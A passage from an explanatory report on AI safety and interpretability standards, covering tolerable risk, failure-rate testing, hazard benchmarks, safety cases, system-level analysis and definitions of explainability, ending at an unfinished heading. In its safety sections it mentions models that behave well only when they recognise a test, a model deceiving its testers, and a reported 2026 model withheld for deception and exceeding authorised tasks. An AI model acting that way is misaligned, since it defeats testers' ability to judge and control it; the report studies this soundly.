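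The case for using both kinds of standard is stronger, because they cover different parts of the claim. A horizontal standard could require the provider of the CV tool to report its accuracy for each type of document and to set the tolerance before testing. Only a recruitment standard could reasonably require the test to include scanned forms and foreign qualifications, and set a minimum score for each. Without such a rule, the provider could declare that the tool is for typed CVs and leave scanned forms out of the test. The hospital would then have to notice that declaration before it started using the tool on scans.

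## Safety as tolerable risk

Safety concerns the harm a system's behaviour can lead to, while robustness concerns whether the system keeps performing. A CV tool can read scanned forms as accurately as typed ones and still put the wrong nurse on a ward, and a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may be working perfectly. Product engineers, machine-learning researchers and companies building the most capable models count different events as safety failures.

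### Three meanings of safety

Product engineers take their definition from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which tells committees how to address safety in their standards. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on their society's current values. A bread knife can therefore be safe even though bread knives cut people every day. In the guide's first edition, ISO/IEC had already defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm.

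The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They advise committees to name the objective instead, for example by writing "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet". A standard that followed this advice would replace "safe chatbot" with a description such as "chatbot that refuses to explain how to make explosives", which is also much easier to test.

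TS 5723, the ISO/IEC vocabulary that NIST uses in its risk framework, defines a safe system differently, as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This definition includes neither probability nor tolerance, so a strict reader could call every moving car unsafe. It is also easy to evade, because whoever defines the conditions can leave out the dangerous ones. Guide 51 prevents this by including reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but could readily predict from how people behave. For example, a provider that sells CV software to a hospital could readily predict that the hospital will use it on nurses.

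Machine-learning researchers used the word "safety" more narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about preventing accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or disable its vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess.

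Developers of the most capable models also worry about people deliberately using a model to do harm and about models escaping human control. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework for these developers. It lists misuse and loss of control among the factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic harm. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks what its models can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in improving AI itself. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

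Suppose the hospital also has a self-driving cart that carries linen along its corridors. The three meanings classify the following cases differently:

| Case | Guide 51 | Accident research | Developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cart misses a visitor, who breaks an arm | Unsafe if such injuries are more likely than people tolerate | An accident | Too small to count as severe |
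| A chatbot gives a terrorist accurate instructions for a weapon | Unsafe if the misuse was foreseeable and the risk intolerable | Not an accident, because the user intended the harm | A failure |
| A model deceives its testers, and nobody is hurt | At most a hazard | A design fault, but no accident yet | Can be a failure |

A developer could therefore announce progress on safety after teaching a model to refuse questions about weapons, even if that training did not make any cart less likely to hit a visitor. None of the three meanings is wrong, but a requirement that a system be "safe" has to specify which one applies. Guide 51's definition of harm also leaves out harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination.

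Guide 51 does not settle how far foreseeable misuse extends. Its examples of users whose behaviour a supplier should predict are elderly people, children and people with disabilities, not criminals, and the concern is that they might misunderstand a product. A supplier can use hospital records to estimate how often children put small parts in their mouths. Records are much less useful for estimating how often people will use a new model to design a pathogen, because such people adapt to obstacles and the event may never have happened before. Developers therefore tend to assess what a model could enable someone to do, and treat the probability that someone will do it as unknown.

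### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

Functional safety has the most developed method of quantifying safety. This engineering discipline deals with the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. Its main standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical and electronic systems in any industry.

An engineer begins by listing the hazards and estimating how severe the harm from each could be. The probability of harm depends, according to ISO/IEC, on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose that about once a year someone steps in front of the linen cart in a way that its steering software doesn't handle. A separate safety function is supposed to stop the cart. If the hospital tolerates one collision in 500 years, the safety function may fail with a probability of at most

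permitted failure probability = tolerable collisions per year / demands per year = 0.002 / 1 = 0.002

or once in 500 demands. If half the people in the corridor could jump aside, the permitted probability would double to 0.004. On a ward for patients who cannot walk unaided, it would stay at 0.002.

IEC 61508 groups such figures into four safety integrity levels. For functions needed no more than once a year, the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limits as one dangerous failure in 10 demands at level 1, one in 100 at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 4. The cart needs level 2, since 0.002 (one in 500) lies between one in 100 and one in 1,000.

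The 500 years came from a judgement about how much risk people will tolerate. IEC leaves such judgements to others. The draft of the next edition of its standard, whose scope appears in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, does not specify which level a particular industry needs. The draft requires engineers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but it does not set requirements for protecting a system against them.

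Once engineers know how much they have to reduce a risk, Guide 51 sets the order of measures they should try: first changing the design to remove the hazard, then adding guards and protective devices, and only then informing users. Design changes come first because guards can fail and people don't always follow instructions. For the cart, the hospital could first lower the top speed, then fit a bumper that cuts the power, and finally put up a sign. A chatbot's developer could similarly leave dangerous material out of the training data, then filter the answers, and finally forbid harmful uses in the terms of service. A developer that relied mostly on the terms of service would be relying on the weakest of these measures.

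### What changes when a component is learned

Permitted failure rates suited hardware, where parts wear out at random. Software fails systematically, with the same fault producing the same error whenever the circumstances recur, so engineers also control how people write, review and test it. These controls work because engineers can check each part against a written specification, which a learned component often lacks.

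The most detailed international account of the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose the cart uses a neural network to recognise people. Its training images take the place of a written definition of what a person looks like. In ordinary safety software, each hazard has its own countermeasure, which testers can check separately, but adding training images of people in wheelchairs may change how well the network recognises children. Testers also cannot base their tests on the program's structure in the usual way, and the network can become less accurate as the hospital changes, for example when staff get new uniforms.

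TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards, as a simple formula might if engineers set its parameters by hand. Class II technology needs additional methods because existing standards are not enough. For Class III, nobody knew of a sufficient set of methods when the report came out in 2024. A second scale describes how the technology is used, from making automated decisions inside the safety system (A1) to having no influence on it (D). The cart's neural network might be Class II at best, and if it alone decided when to brake, its level would be A1.

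The hospital could avoid much of this difficulty by fitting a laser scanner that stops the cart whenever anything comes within a metre, whatever the neural network has recognised. The scanner would be the safety function, and engineers could assess it by established methods. But the cart would also stop for every laundry bag on the floor. A person can supervise instead, but this does not always reduce the risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who, unaware of black ice on the road, takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

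For learned components that remain in the safety system, TR 5469 bases the test data on the list of hazards. Every dangerous scenario must appear in the data, in all its reasonable variations and with enough diverse examples, and the system's outputs must be stable when the input varies in expected ways. High average accuracy is not enough, because a detector that recognises 99.9% of people could still miss everyone who uses a walking frame.

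TR 5469 also bases tolerable risk on the current state of the art, whereas Guide 51 refers to the values of society. These criteria can lead to different conclusions. If every available detector misses one child in 200, that miss rate might be tolerable under the state of the art, but few parents would accept it.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it only provides information. BSI explain that ISO/IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, because the existing general standards do not deal comprehensively with AI. Part 1 will contain the requirements and is meant for use with functional-safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) still described TS 22440 as a draft on 30 June.

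The third edition of IEC 61508 is closer to completion. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft that BSI released for comment applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a safety integrity level. Unless TS 22440 is finished soon, the new edition will rely on requirements that are not yet final.

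In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a document for carmakers. According to ISO's *Road vehicles*, it covers the whole life of an AI system in a vehicle, from deriving safety requirements and checking that the data are complete to collecting evidence for an argument that the vehicle is safe. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

### Three million clean trials

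One way around the missing specification is to treat the learned component as a closed box and count its failures. Statistics limits what this can show. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

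(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. A thousand clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 million trials in all.

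| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures allowed, at most | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 demands | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 demands | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 |

A laboratory could run enough trials for the linen cart, which would need about 1,500 without a failure to show its rate of one in 500. For functions that operate continuously, IEC 61508 counts failures per hour, and level 2 allows fewer than one in a million hours. Showing that rate would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a single machine. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same calculation for cars. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars kill no more often than American drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million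 miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If a judge model catches only a fifth of them, as the one in *Catching One in Five* did, then n trials with no detected failures bound the true rate at 15/n, and showing a rate below one in a million takes 15 million trials. The trials must resemble real use, so a million variations on one question provide much less evidence than a million different questions. The system must also stay the same. Strictly speaking, testing must start again after every update to a model, unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

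Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining protections. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one harmful request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses one dangerous answer in 1,000, one harmful request in a million gets a dangerous answer. Testers can check each part with about 3,000 trials without a failure. But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the chatbot and filter fail independently. If the filter learned from the same examples as the chatbot, it may miss a tenth of the chatbot's dangerous answers, and the combined rate would be one in 10,000. Testers would then have to measure how often both fail together, which takes many more trials than checking each part separately.

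### Hazard tests for chatbots

Testers measure a chatbot's safety by sending it requests that invite harmful answers and counting how often it gives them. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known shared test of this kind, which MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, released in December 2024. The test covers twelve categories of hazard: violent crime, sex-related crime, non-violent crime, child sexual exploitation, weapons capable of mass killing, suicide and self-harm, intellectual property, privacy, defamation, hate, sexual content, and specialised advice such as medical or legal advice.

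For each category, a written standard explains which answers count as violations. About 12,000 prompts are public, for practice, and another 12,000 are secret, so that developers cannot train their models on them. A group of language models grades the answers, and the share of violations determines one of five grades. A system is "Excellent" if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are violations. The other grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, made up of smaller models that anyone can download:

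| Grade | Violations compared with the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very good | less than half as many |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | between 1.5 and 3 times as many |
| Poor | more than 3 times as many |

Comparing a chatbot with other models makes it possible to publish a grade before anyone has agreed on how many violations are tolerable. The state of the art plays a similar role in TR 5469. But a grade of "Good" means only that the chatbot is about as safe as those models were at a certain time, so a chatbot with poor safety can earn it if their safety was also poor.

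Errors by the grading models can also change a grade. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful answers and clears 98% of harmless ones. If the reference system violates the standard in 4% of its answers and a new chatbot in 1%, the chatbot's violation rate is a quarter of the reference system's, and it should be graded "Very good". But the rates measured with this judge would be 5.5% and 2.9%, a ratio of 0.52, which lowers the grade to "Good". No chatbot could be graded "Excellent" with this judge, because even one with no violations would have a measured rate of 2%.

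The test measures how often a chatbot gives a bad answer to a hazardous request. It does not measure risk as Guide 51 defines it, because it leaves out how many users make such requests, whether the answers help them, and how badly anyone gets hurt. If users send a service a million such requests a day, a chatbot graded "Excellent" could give up to 1,000 bad answers. Most might do no harm because the information is easy to find elsewhere, but a single answer about a pathogen could do more harm than all the rest. The test also uses only single prompts, while someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can keep rephrasing a request until the chatbot answers it.

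### Safety scores that follow capability

A model can also score well on safety simply because it is more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined many language models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one capability score per model, using the single dimension that explained most of the differences between models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

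Scores on many of the benchmarks closely followed model capability. For example, a larger model would usually score better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, without any work on honesty. More capable models tended to score worse on benchmarks that measured whether models would help with weapons or deceive others for gain. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the result depended on the measure used. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, followed capability closely, while a measure of calibration error alone did not.

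Ren and colleagues concluded that developers could present ordinary progress as safety progress, and they recommended that benchmark designers report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capability. Desai and colleagues found the same problem in the bias benchmark BBQ.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Under Guide 51, a cart that is better at recognising people is safer, whether its developer was trying to improve safety or vision. The correlation matters when someone asks whether safety work has had an effect, or whether a more capable model will bring new dangers. For misuse, the correlation can be negative, because a model that knows more chemistry is more useful to poisoners as well as students. A standard that requires a minimum safety score should therefore specify which of the three meanings of safety the benchmark measures,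 and require each model's capability to be reported beside the score.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, several industries require a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The argument starts from a claim, such as "the cart's risk to people in the corridors is tolerable", and divides it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence an assessor can examine, such as a test report or a calculation. TR 5469 mentions safety cases as a way to show that the methods chosen for an AI component together result in an acceptable risk.

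*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models become more capable. The third, that the model would behave well, requires evidence about how it will act when nobody is checking, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test.

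A safety case is useful because it exposes the assumptions between a test result and a conclusion. In a case for the chatbot with a filter, the claim that the chatbot and the filter fail independently would be written down, so an assessor could challenge it. But the people who write the case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the aircraft had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire, largely because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a long record of service was safe anyway. A standard for safety cases would need to require a reviewer who looks for reasons to reject them.

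### Safety of the whole system

The Nimrod review blamed organisations as well as the aircraft's design. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and managers, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Her method for anticipating such accidents is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and then examines every control action. Failing to take an action can be unsafe, and so can taking it when it does harm, taking it too early or too late, stopping it too soon, or continuing it too long. Finally, the analyst looks for possible causes of each of these.

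*The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) describes a case well suited to the method. When a ship takes on liquid hydrogen, an AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that control room operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. An STPA analyst would ask why an operator might act too late on a correct warning. The operator may have seen many false alarms that week, may not know what the system can detect, or may have a manager who complains about every interruption. None of these is a failure of the AI system, and testing its predictions would not reveal them.

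Flehmig and colleagues observe that STPA identifies such problems but gives them no place in the formula for risk, which usually consists of accident scenarios, their likelihoods and their consequences. They propose adding a factor for socio-technical alignment (STA):

R = STA × {scenarios, likelihoods, consequences}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. STA combines separate ratings of the technology (such as how well it explains its limits), the people (such as their competence and trust in the system) and the organisation (such as its safety culture and training). Flehmig and colleagues compare the hydrogen system before and after engineers add two safeguards, one that monitors the AI and one that checks its input data. The safeguards appear to reduce the risk under the traditional formula,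 but the new one allows for the possibility that they may confuse operators, who now have more alarms to interpret.

The observation is sound, but the formula is less convincing. Flehmig and colleagues assign no numbers to the hydrogen case, do not specify how to combine the three ratings, and acknowledge that the variable still needs formal validation. The range is also odd if × means multiplication. Suppose alignment was at 1 before the safeguards, and the safeguards halve the technical risk. Even the worst alignment would only return the risk to its original level, so the formula could never show the increase they warn about. At the other end of the range, a company that rated its own alignment at 0.01 could cut its calculated risk a hundredfold. As they concede, the likelihoods in the traditional formula can also already reflect human and organisational factors. An analyst who included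 late reactions there and again in STA would count them twice.

An experiment with AI agents provides better evidence for the system view. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Giving the agents a group chat or having them criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

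A certificate for a single agent would therefore be weak evidence that a team of such agents is safe, and the two remedies that worked concern organisation rather than the agents. This supports the claim that safety is a property of the whole system, at least for the tasks in the study. Component tests are still useful, because a model that gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent brings that hazard to every product that uses it, and a cart with a blind detector is dangerous however well the hospital trains its staff. A standard can reasonably set limits for components, as long as it does not treat a passing component as proof that the whole system is safe. Under IEC 61508, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but according to BSI, the draft third edition does not consider in detail the human-factor requirements for designing such a system.

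### When a developer applies its own criteria

Developers of the most capable models currently make many of these judgements themselves. Barrett and colleagues advise them to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to use their risk assessments when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. OpenAI publicly made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

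Under Guide 51, deception in a test is not a harm, and the product had no outside users to injure. OpenAI treated the behaviour itself as the failure, which is a sensible precaution if deceptive models are likely to cause harm later. But Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society, and here OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself.

The decision shows that internal criteria can stop a release even when holding the model back costs the company money. To use those criteria for comparison, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI counts deceptive acts, which tasks it tests, and how many such acts it accepts. Without these details, another laboratory could not repeat the test, and outsiders could not tell whether a model that passed a competitor's own alignment tests would also meet OpenAI's criteria.

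## Interpretability as what people can understand and use

A test can show that a model behaves deceptively but not why it does so. People want explanations of AI systems for other reasons too. An engineer wants to find a fault, the hospital manager wants to know what to do with a score of 72, and a rejected nurse wants to know what counted against her. Standards bodies, lawmakers and researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" for all these needs, but they disagree about which word covers which need.

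### Competing definitions

NIST's 2023 risk framework treats explainability as a representation of how a system works, and interpretability as the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. A diagram of the CV tool's scoring model would make the tool more explainable, while a note telling the hospital manager that a high score means "resembles people whom accounting firms hired" would make it more interpretable.

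NIST has changed how it defines these terms. In 2021, it defined explainability by the user's perception of how a model works, such as what output to expect from a given input. Its 2023 framework defines explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms, which an engineer can produce without involving any user. The 2023 framework places the question of why a system made a decision under interpretability, but NIST's 2024 plan for standards places it under explainability and describes interpretability as helping people understand how to act on an output.

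ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes this definition but prefers the term "explicability", which it summarises as "show your working". Much of what it asks for is documentation of a system's purpose and data sources, so that someone can answer questions such as why the developer chose a particular dataset.

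ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), usually cited as TS 6254, acknowledges that the field uses its terms inconsistently and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. Its definition refers to the reasons for a system's behaviour rather than important factors, and to "a given human audience" rather than "humans". Specifying the audience is an improvement because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a nurse.

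The word "reasons" causes more difficulty. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification counts both rationales and justifications as reasons. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information that would be enough to reach the same decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the CV tool rejects a nurse because of a career break, but the explanation given is that she lacks a required certificate. If the missing certificate would be enough to reject her, the explanation is a justification and meets the draft's definition, even though the tool never checked for certificates.

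Machine-learning researchers often call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow, like a short list of rules. The draft calls this intrinsic interpretability and notes that a model with millions of parameters usually lacks it. It also separates a closed box, from which outsiders can get only outputs, from an opaque box, which people cannot understand even with full access. A language model that anyone can download is not a closed box, but it is still opaque. Other researchers use "interpretability" to mean trying to work out what happens inside such a network, which they call mechanistic interpretability.

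### What European law asks for

Article 13 of the AI Act is closest to NIST's 2023 meaning of interpretability. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider might comply without explaining individual scores. The Act's preamble goes further and states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*. For recruitment tools and the other uses listed in Annex III, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

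According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a deployer's decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the systems in Annex III and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

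EU data protection law already gives people a related right to an explanation of automated decisions. In one case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

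The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". This seems to exclude a justification the system never used, so an explanation could meet the draft definition in TS 6254 but not the court's requirement.

### One tool under several definitions

Suppose the provider now sells the CV tool in two versions. The points version adds up points for six items on a CV and shows the points for each, but doesn't explain what the total means. The network version uses a large neural network and gives no reasons for its scores, but the provider has tested it on nurses. Next to a score of 72, for example, it shows the share of earlier applicants with similar scores who did well in their first year.

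| Definition | Points version | Network version |
|---|---|---|
| NIST 2023, explainability: how the system works | Meets it | Fails |
| NIST 2023, interpretability: what the output means for the user's purpose | Fails | Meets it |
| ISO/IEC 22989: important factors in understandable form | Meets it | Fails |
| Machine learning: simple enough to follow | Meets it | Fails |
| Article 13: deployers can interpret and use the output | Doubtful | Probably meets it |
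| Article 86: main elements of the decision | Easy to state | Hard to state |

A manager using the points version can check the addition and still mistake a score of 72 for a 72% chance of success. With the network version, she knows what the score predicts but can't tell a rejected nurse what lowered it. Neither version alone can provide everything Article 86 requires, because the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision, which depends on how the hospital uses it. Here, a truthful explanation would have to say that the tool rejected the nurse before anyone read her application.

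### Three levels of evaluation

An explanation should be understandable to its audience and true of the system. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, treats these as separate principles, called "meaningful" and "explanation accuracy". A printout of every parameter in a neural network would be accurate but meaningless to a nurse, and "You need more experience" is easy to understand but may be false. The report's other two principles are that a system should provide explanations, and that it should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

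In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability by how closely they resemble real use. An application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. For the CV tool, hospital managers would shortlist nurses with and without explanations, and researchers would compare the quality of the shortlists. A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, so volunteers with no hospital experience might read an explanation and predict whether the tool will shortlist the applicant. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a model, as a proxy for human understanding.

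Evaluations without people are the cheapest, and a laboratory can repeat them exactly. But Doshi-Velez and Kim think they mainly suit kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable. Without such evidence, the formula may not be valid. For example, a provider could cut a tool's list of rules from twelve to six and report that the tool had become twice as interpretable, even though managers understood it no better.

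### Fidelity, stability and simulatability

Many explanation methods build a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Fidelity measures how well the imitation works:

fidelity = cases in which the simple model and the system agree / all cases

The draft of TS 6254 has a similar measure, behavioural accuracy, which compares the system's actual decisions with the outcomes an explanation leads to.

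Suppose the hospital is short of nurses, so the CV tool shortlists 900 of 1,000 applicants and rejects 100. The provider explains its decisions with a short list of rules:

| Applicants | Number | Rules agree with the tool | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Rejected | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The provider can truthfully advertise 95% fidelity. But the rules cannot explain 40 of the rejections, because they would have shortlisted those applicants, and rejected applicants are the most likely to ask for an explanation. A single rule that shortlisted everyone would reach 90% fidelity without explaining any rejection. A standard that uses fidelity should therefore require a separate figure for each outcome, and probably for each group of applicants.

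An explanation can agree perfectly with the tool's decisions and still not give their real cause. The rules might use years of experience while the tool penalises career breaks. As long as the applicants with breaks are also those with less experience, the rules and the tool will agree, and the hospital won't learn that the tool puts women at a disadvantage.

Stability measures whether explanations stay similar when the input barely changes or when someone runs the same method again. If each explanation names the most important factors, one simple measure is

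stability = factors named in both explanations / factors named in either

Suppose two applicants' CVs differ by a month of experience and both score 57. The explanation for one lists a career break, a foreign qualification and short jobs. The other lists a career break, the layout of the CV and a missing reference. They share one factor out of five, so stability is 0.2. Methods that rely on random sampling can also give different explanations for the same CV on different runs. An applicant who receives two conflicting explanations has reason to distrust both. But high stability does not make an explanation true, because a program that always gave lack of experience as the reason would score 1.

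Simulatability concerns people. The draft of TS 6254 defines it as people's ability to apply a system's criteria in their heads and arrive at its output. Experimenters usually measure how much an explanation helps:

simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

If managers correctly predict the tool's decision for 60% of applicants without an explanation and 85% with one, the gain is 25 percentage points. The explanation should not reveal the answer during the test, for instance by stating that an applicant's score is too low. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal avoided this problem by showing people explanations while they learned how a model behaved, then removing them for the prediction test. Of the five methods tested, only one clearly helped people predict a model's output on new cases, and only on data in table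 form. Another helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a provider cannot replace such a test with a satisfaction survey.

Better predictions need not lead to better decisions. Suppose the tool is right about 80 of 100 nurses and wrong about 20, and a manager can override it:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
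|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations the manager accepts | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Mistakes the manager corrects | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right decisions in total | 82 | 82 |

With the explanation, the manager trusts the tool more, both when it is right and when it is wrong. The quality of the decisions stays the same, even if she has become much better at predicting what the tool will do. The hospital may still be worse off, because it relies on her to catch mistakes and she now catches fewer.

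### What happens when people use explanations

Experiments have produced similar results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw a model that used two features of each apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms), and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, half saw the model's formula and half saw only a black box. A fifth group had no model. The researchers chose the apartments and adjusted the models so that all versions predicted the same prices, which meant that any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

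After practising on ten apartments, participants assessed twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The model priced the last two apartments much too high. Both were unusual, and one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet.

As expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because participants' own estimates were generally less accurate than the model's. On the unusual apartments, contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who saw a black box.

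These findings held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US median. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Goldstein and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange apartments. In the fourth experiment, they added a message to some screens pointing out that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the formula were again worse at correcting mistakes, but not when the message was shown.

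The participants were online workers, not estate agents, and the experiments used only two apartments to test whether they could catch mistakes. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that showing people a model's formula makes them better at supervising it. They also suggest that a provider that wants managers to catch errors may achieve more by flagging unusual CVs than by displaying the scoring formula. NIST's 2021 draft had warned that transparency may create information overload. An annex to the draft of TS 6254 lists the same concern, along with the concern that explanations can be too persuasive.

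Explanations of individual decisions can also be too persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People helped by the system were more accurate than people or the system alone. Explanations did not improve accuracy further, but they made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

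*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a more encouraging result. Across five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance of wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations may have failed elsewhere because they did not make checking much easier. Knowing that the CV tool gave 12 points for experience does not help a manager check whether the applicant would be a good nurse. A link to the line of the CV where the tool found the applicant's licence would let the manager check that fact in seconds.

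### Whether explanations are true of the model

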